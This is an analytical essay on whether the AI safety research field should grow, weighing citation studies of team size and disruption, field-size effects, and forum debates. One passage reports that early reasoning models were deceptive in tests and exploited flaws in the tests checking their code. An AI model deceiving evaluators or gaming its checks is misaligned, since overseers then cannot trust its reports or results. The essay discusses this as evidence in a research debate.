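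Huang and Xie's prize test still doesn't establish that 1D measures disruption. Committees give prizes for important work, which can either displace earlier ideas or develop them. The Bose–Einstein experiment clearly developed earlier ideas, and it won a Nobel Prize, so a low score for a prize-winning paper isn't necessarily an error. A measure that gave every important paper a high score would pass the test perfectly, even though it couldn't distinguish work that displaces ideas from work that develops them. Huang and Xie note that recognition may reflect influence, importance or the habits of award committees as well as disruption.

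One reason 1D may do well with prize-winning papers is that its formula tends to give higher scores to papers with more citations. Suppose a paper has 15 citations, one of the citing papers also cites a particular reference, and 30 other papers cite the reference but not the paper. The score for that reference is (14 − 1) ÷ 45, or about 0.29. If the paper had 150 citations and ten of the citing papers also cited the reference, the score would be (140 − 10) ÷ 180, or about 0.72, even though the proportion citing both is the same. Prize-winning papers usually have a great many citations. Papers from larger teams also have more citations on average, so popularity could explain some of the rise in 1D with team size.

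A better test would use only important papers and ask experts, without showing them any scores, which ones displaced earlier work and which extended it. Wu and colleagues came closer in 2019. They asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their own fields, and the standard index ranked a disruptive paper above a developmental one about 83 percent of the time. But the interviewers had first shown the scholars the Bak and Bose–Einstein papers as examples of the two kinds, which may have steered them towards papers that the index would classify the same way.

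Supporters of the 2019 finding have also relied on prizes. Wu and colleagues cited the high average score of 877 Nobel papers, 0.10, as evidence that the standard index works. If prizes can't validate 1D, they are weak evidence for the standard index too.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the size of prize-winning teams. Huang and Xie report that Nobel papers have an average of 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same domain and decade. Wu and colleagues found that disruptive papers from small teams were nearly three times as common among Nobel papers as among others in the same journals and years. Both findings can be true, since a few very large collaborations could raise the average while most prizes went to small teams.

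### What remains unsettled

Lin, Yang and Wu also report that larger teams remain more likely to produce strongly developmental work after controlling for the length of the reference list. This is good evidence that large teams develop existing ideas. It doesn't show whether small teams are more likely to produce the most disruptive papers, because they could produce fewer extremely developmental papers without producing more extremely disruptive ones.

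Their claim that there is no evidence the standard index depends systematically on reference-list length is harder to accept. The formula allows such a dependence, earlier researchers had documented it, and Huang and Xie found it in tens of millions of papers. The better defence is that the dependence does not account for the whole difference between large and small teams.

The direction of the result changes with the adjustment that researchers make and the period over which they count citations:

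| Study | Method | Larger teams' papers are |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Standard index, no control for reference lists | less disruptive |
| Petersen and colleagues | Regression control for list length, five years of citations | very slightly more disruptive |
| Lin, Li and Wu | Same regression, 20 or more years of citations | less disruptive |
| Huang and Xie | References deleted at random, any window from two years up | more disruptive |
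| Huang and Xie | One-reference index | more disruptive |
| Lin, Yang and Wu | Control for list length | more often strongly developmental |

With a longer citation window, the small-team advantage returns in the regressions but not after Huang and Xie's deletions, so late recognition of small teams' work cannot account for all the disagreement between the results. Nobody in the exchange has explained why these two ways of adjusting for reference lists give different results over long periods.

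A long reference list can mean different things. If each additional author contributes a few favourite papers, length is mostly noise and researchers should control for it. If large teams cite more because they build on more existing work, length is part of what makes their papers developmental, and controlling for it would hide a real difference. Both probably happen. Citation databases do not record why an author included a reference, so a larger sample alone will not separate the two explanations.

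Team size may also be a proxy for how a team is organised. *The golden cage of science* (2026), another October preprint, compares papers by the gap in prestige between their first and last authors, measured from their citation records. Disruption falls as the gap widens, in large and small teams alike. It is also generally lower with more collaboration, but large teams whose first and last authors have similar prestige can score about as high as small teams. If hierarchy explains some of the pattern, cutting a team from ten people to five under the same senior professor might change little. In the 2019 study, small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones, which hints at something similar.

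Huang and Xie decline to interpret their result as causal and say they have not estimated the effect of adding an author. Lin, Yang and Wu describe what larger teams are more likely to produce, which is also an association. In their earlier defence, Lin, Li and Wu do write of the "negative impact" of team size, but their regressions are observational, like those of 2019. None of these studies shows how adding a sixth person to a five-person team would affect its next paper.

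Both sides' October papers are preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed. Earlier, *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* described the debate over team size as "not yet settled", and the October papers have sharpened the disagreement about measurement but not resolved it. The claim that large teams more often extend existing work has held up better than the claim that small teams more often displace it. Neither claim is well supported for computer science, where even the 2019 study did not find its usual pattern.

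## The argument from small teams to a small field, premise by premise

Suppose small teams really do produce more disruptive work, and that they do so because they are small. Someone could then argue against adding AI safety researchers as follows:

1. Small teams do more disruptive work than large teams.
2. AI safety needs disruptive work.
3. Adding researchers to the field makes its teams larger.
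4. Therefore, adding researchers reduces the work that AI safety needs.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines two claims people have made separately: that disruptive research groups tend to be small, and that thousands of extra researchers would not solve AI safety's hardest problems. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the argument to any particular critic of growth.

The argument works only if team size has a causal effect, so that a team of five that grew to ten would become less likely to produce disruptive work. The citation studies do not establish this. Even if it is true, the conclusion follows only if growth in the field enlarges existing teams without adding enough new ones to compensate.

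### When new researchers make teams larger

The claim that adding researchers to the field makes teams larger conflates field size with team size. A field can double by adding teams of the same size, so whether growth enlarges teams depends on whether new researchers join existing teams or form new ones. That could vary from year to year or between employers.

The claim was closer to the truth when the field was tiny. By one rough estimate, about five people worked full time on technical AI safety in the early 2010s, and some people then imagined that a small team, perhaps with one philosopher, would build a safe AI by itself. If a field is one team of five, a sixth researcher either joins that team or works alone, so people had little reason to distinguish the size of the team from the size of the field.

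Today the claim is true when a new researcher joins an existing group and works on its current project. This is probably common, because someone fresh from a degree or a training programme usually needs a supervisor, and existing groups have supervisors, funding and computers. If 60 people join the 120 teams of five in this way, the average team grows to 5.5 people and the number of teams stays at 120.

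However, a group can hire people without enlarging its research teams. A group of five that grows to ten may run two projects with five people on each. If each project produces its own paper, citation studies count two teams of five, even though all ten people share an office and a manager.

Hiring can also let people stop dividing their time between teams. Suppose 600 researchers each belong to two teams, which gives 240 teams of five. If the field hires another 600 people and everyone now works in only one team, there are still 240 teams of five, but each gets twice as much working time. It would be odd to expect these teams' work to be less disruptive just because the field had doubled.

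A third possibility is that teams grow and then divide. If each team starts with five people, hires one a year and splits into two teams of five when it reaches ten, the field doubles every five years, growing about 15 percent a year. With a steady mix of newer and older teams, the average team size stays the same, although every team is growing. Someone who followed a new team for three years would see it grow from five people to eight and might wrongly conclude that the field was moving towards large teams.

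The lists in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and its 2022 predecessor are the best available evidence on where new researchers have gone. According to them, the field grew mainly by adding organisations, which counts against the idea that most growth has gone into existing groups. But nobody has published a comparable count of teams, and a new organisation with eight employees might have one team of eight or two teams of four.

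### Ten thousand people in hundreds of organisations

In a September 2022 essay, a writer on an online forum made a similar argument. The writer said slow progress on alignment was no reason to despair, because only about 150 people were working full time on technical AI safety. That is about half of McAleese's estimate for the same year. The writer thought the problem might need tens of thousands of researchers over several decades.

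One commenter doubted that 10,000 people would help. The commenter argued that a company with a hard technical problem assigns its best people to it and supports them well, rather than assigning 10,000 people, and that a group of 20 often does better than an effort involving thousands. The commenter's example was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which they said would have been less successful with 10,000 employees. FTX collapsed two months after the comment, so it is a poor example, but the general point about companies doesn't depend on it.

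The author replied that 10,000 people would be unwieldy in one organisation, but that they could work in hundreds of organisations or independently. Each person would deal with about as many colleagues as before. For example, 500 organisations of 20 people would employ all 10,000. If each organisation had four teams of five, there would be 2,000 teams, none larger than a typical small team today. This would require more than seven times as many technical organisations as the 66 on McAleese's 2025 list.

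This reply answers the comparison with companies, because a company that puts thousands of people on one problem has to coordinate them, while most groups in a field can ignore one another. When the commenter added that large companies are usually less innovative than small ones, the author pointed out that this is no reason to want fewer small companies. Evidence against growing the field would have to show that having more startups leads to less innovation.

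The commenter had two other objections that don't depend on team size. One was that experienced researchers were already spending their time on newcomers. The other was that most people who enter alignment research want guidance and a community, so separate organisations might still pressure one another to conform. If either objection is right, dividing 10,000 people into small teams would not be enough. The two agreed that the field could not usefully absorb that many people at the time.

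### Large laboratories with small teams

Another forum essay, on what makes research teams disruptive, shows how easily the meaning of "team" can shift. Its seven cases range from the two-person collaboration of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were built. The author tentatively concluded, mainly from the 2019 study by Wu and colleagues, that smaller teams are more disruptive, and guessed that the ideal size was about 15.

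In that essay, a team is a fairly independent unit with its own leader, vision and research direction. Wu and colleagues instead counted the authors on each paper, a difference the essay's author noticed. A laboratory of 15 may publish nothing with more than four authors, so a result about author lists can't show that 15 is a better size for a laboratory than 30. The essay's author called 15 a wild guess and would not have been very surprised if the right number were about 100.

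Bell Labs and Los Alamos each had more than 3,000 employees. As far as the author could tell, Bell Labs did much of its research in units of two to five people. It produced the transistor and information theory. Los Alamos developed two bomb designs, each with its own team, and finished three bombs in 30 months. So working in a large organisation did not prevent these researchers from producing major breakthroughs. The cases are weak evidence of how often such organisations succeed, because the author chose them for their success and had no comparison group of failed laboratories.

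The essay's other main ingredients of a successful laboratory include excellent researchers, a clear shared purpose, a leader who understands the research, freedom to choose projects, and an atmosphere where people feel safe to disagree. If these matter more than team size, a funder who only capped it would miss most of what made the laboratories successful.

*Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado, 2009) pooled 104 workplace studies and found that larger teams were somewhat more innovative, with a correlation of about 0.26. When researchers measured the innovation of individual members instead, the correlation with team size was about −0.10 and was not clearly different from zero. These results don't contradict the 2019 study, because innovation at work is much broader than disruption and few of the teams were in basic research. But they do show that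 a larger team can produce more in total even if each member produces slightly less.

### From each team's chances to the field's total

The argument against growth has a similar gap between averages and totals. Its premise is about how likely each team is to do disruptive work, but its conclusion is about how much of that work the whole field does. Calculating the total requires multiplying that likelihood by the number of teams.

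An example with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose there are 120 teams of five, each with a 0.2 percent chance of a breakthrough in any given year, and that the teams succeed or fail independently. The chance that none of them succeeds is 0.998 multiplied by itself 120 times, or about 79 percent. The chance of at least one breakthrough is therefore about 21 percent. The table compares this field with three ways of doubling it:

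| People | Teams | People per team | Yearly chance per team | Expected breakthroughs per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1,200 | 240 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.48 | 38% |
| 1,200 | 120 | 10 | 0.15% | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| 1,200 | 150 | 8 | 0.17% | 0.255 | 22.5% |

All of these chances are illustrative, because nobody knows how likely a safety team is to make a breakthrough, and researchers would disagree about what counts as one. In the table, larger teams are assumed to do worse, with each team's chance falling in a straight line from 0.2 percent for five people to 0.15 percent for ten.

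If all the new researchers join existing teams, the argument works. There are still 120 teams, but each is less likely to succeed, so the chance of at least one breakthrough falls from 21 to 16.5 percent and the average wait for one rises from 4.7 to 6.1 years. If the new researchers form teams of five instead, the wait falls to 2.6 years. The field has the same 1,200 people in both cases, so its size can't explain why the wait gets longer in one and shorter in the other.

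In the last row, 360 of the 600 new researchers join existing teams and 240 form 30 new ones. The average team becomes 60 percent larger, and each team's chance of success falls by 15 percent. The expected total still rises slightly, because there are 25 percent more teams. The total would drop only if each team's chance fell by more than 20 percent, to below 0.16 percent. So adding researchers can make teams larger and less disruptive on average without reducing the amount of disruptive work.

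#### When twice as many teams would do worse

In general, the expected number of breakthroughs is T × p, where T is the number of teams and p is the average chance per team. If the number of teams doubles and the average chance changes to q, the expected number becomes 2T × q, which is smaller than T × p only if q is less than half of p. In the example, doubling the number of teams would reduce the expected number of breakthroughs only if the average chance fell from 0.2 percent to below 0.1 percent.

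Weak newcomers alone could not cause a fall that large. Suppose the 120 original teams keep their 0.2 percent chance and the 120 new ones have only a 0.05 percent chance. The average falls to 0.125 percent, but the expected total rises from 0.24 to 0.30 breakthroughs a year, and the chance of at least one rises to about 26 percent. As long as the original teams do as well as before, adding teams with any chance of success increases the expected total.

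The total can fall only if the new teams make the original ones worse. If the original teams dropped to 0.1 percent because their best people were busy training newcomers, and the new teams managed 0.05 percent, the expected total would be 0.18. The commenter's complaint about experienced researchers losing time is a more serious objection to growth than the small-teams finding because it describes a way that adding teams could harm existing ones.

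*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay that favours faster growth, applies the same distinction to the quality of researchers. It accepts that growth might lower average quality but predicts more impact overall. That prediction is reasonable if weaker researchers only contribute less than others, but less certain if they also take up stronger researchers' time. The essay suggests limiting this problem by keeping high standards for grants and advanced training programmes.

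A larger total also doesn't by itself justify the cost. Doubling a field's budget for a 25 percent increase in expected breakthroughs might be a poor use of money, or an excellent one if a single breakthrough would prevent a catastrophe. The calculation only shows that a lower average doesn't imply a lower total.

#### Shares of papers and work per year

The table lists chances per team per year, which citation studies don't measure. Converting Wu and colleagues' shares of highly disruptive papers (8.6 percent for solo authors, 1.4 percent for teams of ten) into yearly output would require knowing how many papers each kind of team writes in a year.

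A ten-person team would have to publish about six papers for every one by a solo author to produce as many highly disruptive papers. But the team also has ten times as many people. Ten solo authors who each wrote one paper would be expected to produce 0.86 highly disruptive papers in total, about sixty times the 0.014 expected from ten people who wrote one paper together.

The comparison shows that the small-teams finding, read literally, favours dividing people into more teams and gives no reason to employ fewer. But breaking up a ten-person team would not necessarily make its members produce 60 times as much disruptive work. Some projects need ten people, and a team running a large experiment may do what would take one person several years. People who now work in large teams may also do less well alone than those who already choose to work alone.

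#### When the teams share an assumption

The 38 percent chance for 240 teams depends on the teams succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one assumption, such as that researchers can detect deception by looking inside a model, and that this assumption has a 10 percent chance of being true. If it is false, every team fails. If it is true, each team has a 2 percent chance of success, which keeps its overall chance at 0.2 percent.

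With 120 teams, the chance of at least one breakthrough in a year falls from 21 percent to about 9.1 percent. Doubling the number of teams raises it only to 9.9 percent. The chance can never exceed 10 percent, because neither more teams nor more time can make a false assumption true. Doubling the teams still doubles the expected number of breakthroughs, but the extra ones would come mainly when other teams had succeeded anyway.

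Adding teams helps much more if they work on something different. If the additional 120 teams rely on another assumption, unrelated to the first and equally likely to be true, the chance of at least one breakthrough rises from 9.1 to 17.4 percent. So how much new teams add can depend more on their research agendas than on their size. Two teams of ten with different assumptions could be more valuable than four teams of five that share one.

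AI safety researchers may well share more assumptions than you would expect of people at different organizations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many of the field's most prominent researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings with helping them decide to join it. It adds that most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject until quite recently. Many people who joined through the same essays clearly disagree about methods. But a new team of academics who came to the problem another way is probably less likely to repeat the field's existing mistakes than another team recruited from readers of those essays.

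### Which safety problems need new directions

The argument also assumes that AI safety needs disruptive work. In ordinary speech, "disruptive" work introduces new ideas, but a good new idea can score low on the disruption index. If a new method for supervising powerful models built on an older one, and later papers cited both, the new method would count as developmental even if it solved the problem.

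The disruption index is especially hard to rely on in a young field. A paper can displace earlier work only if there is earlier work people would otherwise cite, and parts of AI safety have little of it. AI safety could therefore need new ideas without needing papers that score highly for disruption. If so, the finding that small teams write more of those papers would not show who is best placed to have the ideas.

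Researchers disagree about how much the field needs new ideas. *The Field of AI Alignment*, subtitled a postmortem, opens with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Its author had hoped that alignment would become "paradigmatic", with researchers settling on a shared understanding of the problem and making faster progress, but now considers that hope "basically dead". If most researchers are working on the wrong problems because those problems are easier, more of the same work won't solve alignment.

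Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), writing that barely anyone was tackling the core difficulties of aligning systems more capable than people. Nguyen and peterbarnett say much the same about work on superintelligent AI.

These complaints support the claim that some important problems need new directions, but not a general preference for disruption. The postmortem's author wanted a paradigm because it would speed up progress by letting many people build on the same work, which is developmental research. On this view, the field has started developing its ideas before finding the right ones.

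The opposite view is that researchers can make today's methods work by improving them alongside the models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as arguing that safeguards can evolve "incrementally with our models". Companies have released a series of gradually stronger models, so researchers have been able to test a method, see where it fails and try again. Yudkowsky still fears there is not enough time.

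*Alignment is not solved* gives some of the evidence that optimists have to explain, which is the worrying behaviour of early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful outputs). OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 frequently exploited flaws in the tests used to check its code. The essay still concludes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Finding and fixing such behaviour in each new model takes a lot of testing, much of it developmental.

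The disagreement depends largely on whether researchers will be able to learn from their mistakes. Repeated testing and repair could accomplish a lot if failures remain small and visible as models improve. Success with weaker models would be less reassuring, and the case for new ideas stronger, if a much more capable model could hide its failures or if the first serious failure were irreversible.

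Even without settling this, we can say which tasks are closer to each kind of work. Testing models for dangerous capabilities needs many tasks, repeated runs and updates for each new model. Monitoring thousands of AI agents, or checking whether a known safeguard resists attack, also mostly requires careful development. Adding people usually helps with such tasks, and large teams may be good at them. The claim that large teams extend existing work has held up fairly well, and it would count in their favour here.

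It is harder to see how more development alone would show whether a system far more capable than its overseers is pursuing the goals they intended. Nobody has a method for this that most researchers trust. The theory of how an ideal agent should reason is in a similar position, and very few people work on it. A small team with an unusual idea might contribute more to solving these problems than a large team that extends an existing test.

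Many problems need both new ideas and the work of testing them. Interpretability researchers, for example, need ideas about what to look for inside a model, and they need software, experiments and patient checking to find out whether those ideas work on large models. If a safety idea took 70 years to confirm by experiment, as the Bose–Einstein condensate did, it would probably come too late to help.

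A field that needs both disruptive and developmental work can have both small and large teams. Suppose the 120 teams of five remain as they are, and the field adds 12 teams of 50 to test models and improve safeguards. The number of researchers doubles to 1,200 and the average team grows from 5 to about 9.1, but no small team has gained a member or changed its research. The field has at least as much disruptive work as before and much more developmental work.

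### Why the finding does not show that the field should grow

Evidence about team size cannot show how many researchers a field should have, so it does not support a larger field either. Even if small teams do the most disruptive work and AI safety needs such work, it does not follow that the field should have many more small teams, and so many more researchers.

The field could get more small teams without hiring anyone. Six hundred researchers in 120 teams of five could reorganise into 200 teams of three. If small size itself makes teams more disruptive, each new team would have a higher chance of a breakthrough than each old one, and there would be 80 more teams. Taken alone, the small-teams finding is a better argument for this reorganisation than for doubling the field. Reorganising might still be a bad idea, since some projects need five people and 200 teams would need more leaders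 than 120.

The case for growth also assumes that the new teams would be about as good as the old ones. In the table, 240 teams do better than 120 because every team has the same 0.2 percent chance. Wu and colleagues compared teams of different sizes, not fields with different numbers of teams, so their data can't support this assumption. The next hundred teams might have weaker leaders, repeat existing projects or compete for the same computers. They might also bring ideas that nobody in the field has had. Only studying how fields grow could show which of these effects occur.

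The choice of measure can make growth look successful by definition. If a disruptive paper is one in the top 5 percent of its own field, a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year has 50 of them and a field that publishes 2,000 has 100, even if the additional papers contain no new ideas. Wu and colleagues ranked papers across all of science, which makes the problem smaller for a field as small as AI safety, but a funder who ranked only safety papers would have the full problem.

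Better arguments for growth start with how much work the problem needs. The 2022 essay compared alignment with other hard scientific problems, on which thousands of people often work for decades before anyone makes a major advance. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates how much work researchers have done on alignment and how far they have got, then compares this with the progress on other hard problems after similar effort. Such comparisons are rough because nobody knows which past problem alignment most resembles, and the field may run short of useful projects before it runs short of researchers. But they concern the total amount of research, so they would be just as strong if every safety team had ten members.

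## Reasons a larger field might do worse whatever its team sizes

Some arguments against growth apply equally at any team size, because they concern what happens between teams rather than inside them. The one with the most data behind it is in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, which the Web of Science sorts into 241 subjects such as oncology and applied physics. They measure a field's size by the number of papers it publishes each year. They argue that in larger fields it is harder for new ideas to displace the canon, the small set of papers that most of a field keeps citing.

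### How too many papers could entrench old ones

A researcher in a field with a few hundred papers a year can look at most of them. With tens of thousands a year, researchers have to skim, and they can quickly judge an unfamiliar paper by the famous work it resembles. Chu and Evans argue that overloaded reviewers do the same. Authors learn to present their work as an extension of well-known papers, and an idea that fits none of them is harder to publish and less likely to be read. Each new paper then adds citations to papers that are already highly cited.

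Their other mechanism could operate even if everyone read with an open mind. An idea usually spreads from a few early readers to their colleagues, which takes time. If many new ideas arrive at once, each may spread through a small group without any reaching the whole field. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another.

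The citation data fit this account. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the subject's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the less-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7 percent to slightly above 20 percent.

Across all subjects, the list of the 50 most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. The rank correlation between one year's list and the next, which would be 1 if the order never changed, rose from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer. Papers that become famous in very large fields also seem to do so almost immediately. Among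 papers from 1980 that ever entered the most-cited 0.1 percent, the predicted median wait was nine years in a field of 1,000 papers and less than a year in a field of 100,000.

Chu and Evans also used the disruption index from the 2019 small-teams study:

| Papers per year in the field | Share with a positive score | Share in the top 5 percent for disruption | Implied number in the top 5 percent |
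|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column multiplies the share by the number of papers, a step that Chu and Evans do not take. Even on their figures, the largest field publishes the largest number of highly disruptive papers. As with the teams in the previous section, the total can rise while the average falls. The returns diminish sharply, though, since the third row has 90,000 more papers than the second but only 240 more highly disruptive ones. And 600 such papers competing for attention might change a field less than 88 would.

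#### Size, age and the way of measuring

Part of this pattern may come from how disruption is measured. Chu and Evans count a paper as highly disruptive if it scores at least 0.0256, whatever its field. In a larger field, more papers are likely to cite a given paper's references but not the paper itself, which moves its score towards zero. That doesn't explain why fewer papers have positive scores, but longer reference lists could, and lists have lengthened over the decades in which most fields grew.

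The stability of the most-cited list has a similar weakness. If citations arrive independently, the yearly count for a paper that averages nine citations a year will typically vary by about three, or a third, while the count for one that averages 900 will vary by about 30, or 3 percent. Rankings in a small field would therefore change more from year to year even if researchers in small and large fields chose their references in the same way.

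Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes, the most obvious being a field's age. A young field may try many approaches until one works, settle on it, and grow because it works. Its canon would then become stable and its output would rise without either causing the other. In their supplement, Chu and Evans test this by comparing each subject with itself at different sizes while controlling for the calendar year. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers is associated with a rise of 0.09 in the rank correlation, about the same as the rise associated with the passage of 15 years. Without them, the figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so the controls remove well over half of the effect. They report no such check for the disruption scores, which matter most here.

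Better evidence for an effect of size comes from what individual authors cite. In electrical and electronic engineering, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1 percent when the field was ten times larger. The current size of the field mattered far more than its size when the author started publishing, so veterans who had trained in a smaller field changed their habits too. The overload mechanism predicts this, although field size explains almost none of the variation in which papers people cite.

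Some scientists recognise the description. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, by an immunologist with over fifty years in the subject, connects a change in the field's culture with information overload. It puts the growth in most disciplines' output at about 16-fold over fifty years. But Chu and Evans's regression implies that fifty years of passing time would stabilise a list of most-cited papers nearly three times as much as 16-fold growth would. A scientist who has lived through both could easily mistake an effect of time for an effect of growth.

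A stable canon is also compatible with progress. A 1976 article describing a method for measuring small quantities of protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that it would be hard to call the field stagnant. Researchers cite the article much as they would credit a tool, and they don't expect a new idea to displace it.

### Whether AI safety is a large field

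Chu and Evans count papers rather than researchers, so their result depends on how a field grows as well as on how much. In the example from the first section, 600 researchers who each sign four papers a year, with five authors per paper, produce 480 papers. If the field doubles by adding teams of five, it publishes 960. If it doubles by enlarging its teams to ten and everyone still signs four papers, it still publishes 480. Someone who accepted both this finding and the small-teams finding would therefore face a conflict, because small teams might be more disruptive, but dividing the same people into small teams increases the number of papers.

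At 480 papers a year, AI safety would be below the smallest size for which Chu and Evans give predictions. The real number is uncertain, but the number of researchers limits how high it can be. If 600 researchers published 10,000 papers a year with five authors each, they would have to co-author an average of more than 80 papers each. Even 1,000 papers would require an average of about eight. A broad definition of AI safety would include many more people and papers. Under the narrow definition, the field could probably double and still be near the size at which about half of papers have positive disruption scores.

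This assumes that AI safety researchers mainly read and cite one another. Many of them use methods from machine learning, publish at its conferences and depend on its reviewers. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, which end in 2014, well before the recent boom. If the relevant field is machine learning as a whole, new safety ideas already have to compete with a great many others for attention. But hiring another 600 safety researchers would then enlarge the field by only 0.6 percent, based on Leopold Aschenbrenner's very broad count of 100,000 machine learning researchers.

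So the finding gives little reason to stop AI safety from growing now. It would matter more if the field were publishing many thousands of papers a year and had a canon of its own. The objection would then be to the amount published, so slower growth would only postpone the problem. Splitting into separate agendas might help if researchers on one could safely ignore most papers on the others. Chu and Evans could not test this because the Web of Science does not classify papers finely enough. Other research on how fields develop does not settle the question either, and *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* describes the best ways to grow a new field as still unclear.

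### The median researcher problem

Good ideas might also fail to spread because most people in a field cannot recognise them. In *The Median Researcher Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that ideas spread mostly when they appeal to "roughly-median researchers", not to the most competent ones. His main example is a field where most people understand statistics poorly. The best researchers can see that a popular result rests on bad analysis, but they are outnumbered, and everyone else keeps repeating it.

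Wentworth is referring to the replication crisis, in which many published findings, notably in psychology, did not hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. He supports his explanation with a claimed gap in average IQ between students in fields that replicate badly and those in fields that replicate well. He concludes that a small community of unusually capable people can outperform a whole field fairly easily, because better ideas prevail in that community.

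This argument depends on the median member's ability to judge research, not directly on the number of people in the field. If a field of 600 doubles by adding people who judge research as well as the present members do, the median stays the same. If all 600 newcomers are worse judges than everyone already there, the median falls to about the level of the weakest original member. The previous section's arithmetic showed that weak new teams reduce the total only if they make the original teams worse. Wentworth describes one way this could happen, in which a majority of poor judges influences which results people hear about and which projects look promising.

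#### Replies to Wentworth

Several commenters doubted that researchers have equal influence, as voters do in an election. One thought that the median laboratory leader mattered more, because a leader can discourage bad practices, but added that leaders often chase whatever the system rewards. Another expected about 20% of researchers to have about 80% of the influence. If that is right, a field can take in many inexperienced people without much change in which ideas spread, at least until the newcomers become reviewers and grant-makers.

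Median researchers may also be able to recognise work that they could not have done. One commenter pointed out that engineers are drawn to the work of better engineers because anyone can see whether a machine flies or crashes. The problem is worse where only someone who can do good research can tell it from bad. Both situations occur in AI safety. A researcher can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether a proposed test finds it, and even a beginner can understand the result. Wentworth's argument has more force for theories about systems far more capable than their overseers, because nobody can yet check those theories as clearly.

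The replication crisis has other possible causes too. Psychologists study noisy phenomena, and the public strongly wants answers that their methods cannot yet provide. A commenter contrasted this with planetary science, where evidence is also scarce but much less attention depends on the results. Another remembered a researcher who, before the crisis, had admitted that their work rested on shaky foundations and said that this was how the game was played. If many psychologists felt that way, the problem was more their incentives than their ability, and a smaller field with the same incentives would have had it too.

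In the blunter replies, one commenter distrusted any story that ends with the storyteller's own group being smarter than everyone else, and another asked why a small community would not depend on its own median member. The most convincing answer was that a few leaders can decide whom to admit to a small community, while nobody controls entry to a large field.

Given that answer, the median researcher problem is an argument for being selective about who joins the field. It counts against growth that lowers the typical researcher's judgement, which fast growth probably does more often than slow growth because there is less time to assess and train people. It gives no reason to turn away a hundred newcomers whose judgement is better than the current median researcher's.

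### Conformity, lost time and proxies

The forum commenter who doubted in 2022 that 10,000 people would help argued that dividing them between hundreds of organisations, as someone had suggested, would not stop them from wanting the approval of the same community. The commenter also thought that a growing community becomes more cautious, because its members worry that someone will take a risk that damages everyone's reputation.

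The commenter's main example was the response to COVID-19. More countries and research groups were capable of trying something unusual in 2020 than in any earlier pandemic, yet governments mostly changed their policies together, even though they were legally independent. But governments are a poor model for research teams, because an official who departs from the consensus and fails will take the blame, while a scientist can build a career on an unpopular idea that turns out to be right. The commenter also accepted that there had probably been more scientific innovation than in earlier pandemics, which is the part of the example closest to AI safety research.

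When the essay's author asked for evidence that more start-ups lead to less innovation, the commenter replied that start-up communities in Germany and university incubators had seemed to encourage conformity. Even if these personal impressions are accurate, they show that some groups of start-ups are unoriginal, not that the same places would be more inventive with fewer companies.

The commenter's better point was that start-ups have a rough measure of success, because they eventually make money or fail, and alignment research has nothing comparable. Thousands of newcomers might therefore work towards whatever is easiest to measure. The commenter thought cognitive psychologists had done this by pursuing statistically significant results, and that their whole field had produced less useful insight than Daniel Kahneman alone. The commenter also thought that many newcomers to alignment were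 already confused about the problem and ended up making AI more capable while calling it alignment work.

Small fields can also optimize for bad measures, but the danger probably increases when funders and employers have to assess many people whose work they do not know, because they then rely more on publication counts and benchmark scores. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to growing faster than experienced researchers can judge newcomers' work.

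#### Whether more people have meant more ideas

The author expected growth to increase exploration. There were surprisingly few research agendas, so more people would create more of them and raise the chance that one was correct. The author also found it implausible that the field's size at the time happened to be the best.

The commenter believed that fewer promising new directions had appeared over the previous five years, even as the community grew. Someone else objected that research groups and agendas were multiplying. The commenter agreed about the groups but thought that basically all the agendas were at least five years old, though some had changed their names or emphasis.

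Even if the commenter was right, size may not have been the cause. The first people in a new field may be unusually talented, and they have to invent agendas because there are none to join. Later arrivals can choose an existing one, and they may be quicker to defer to their seniors if people keep telling them they need close mentoring. The author also wondered whether the people the commenter talked to had become more pessimistic about alignment, so every new idea looked bad to them. Counting agendas would not settle the matter, because a new category can contain an old idea, and one old category can contain several new ones.

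#### Why the speed of growth matters

The commenter had often heard leading researchers complain in interviews that their environment had got worse as people with less background joined, though not all of them said so. If newcomers take up experienced researchers' time, the loss depends on how many arrive at once. Suppose each newcomer needs a tenth of an experienced researcher's time for one year. A field of 500 experienced researchers that admits 100 people loses the equivalent of ten researchers that year, or 2 percent. If it admits 1,000, it loses the equivalent of 100, or 20 percent.

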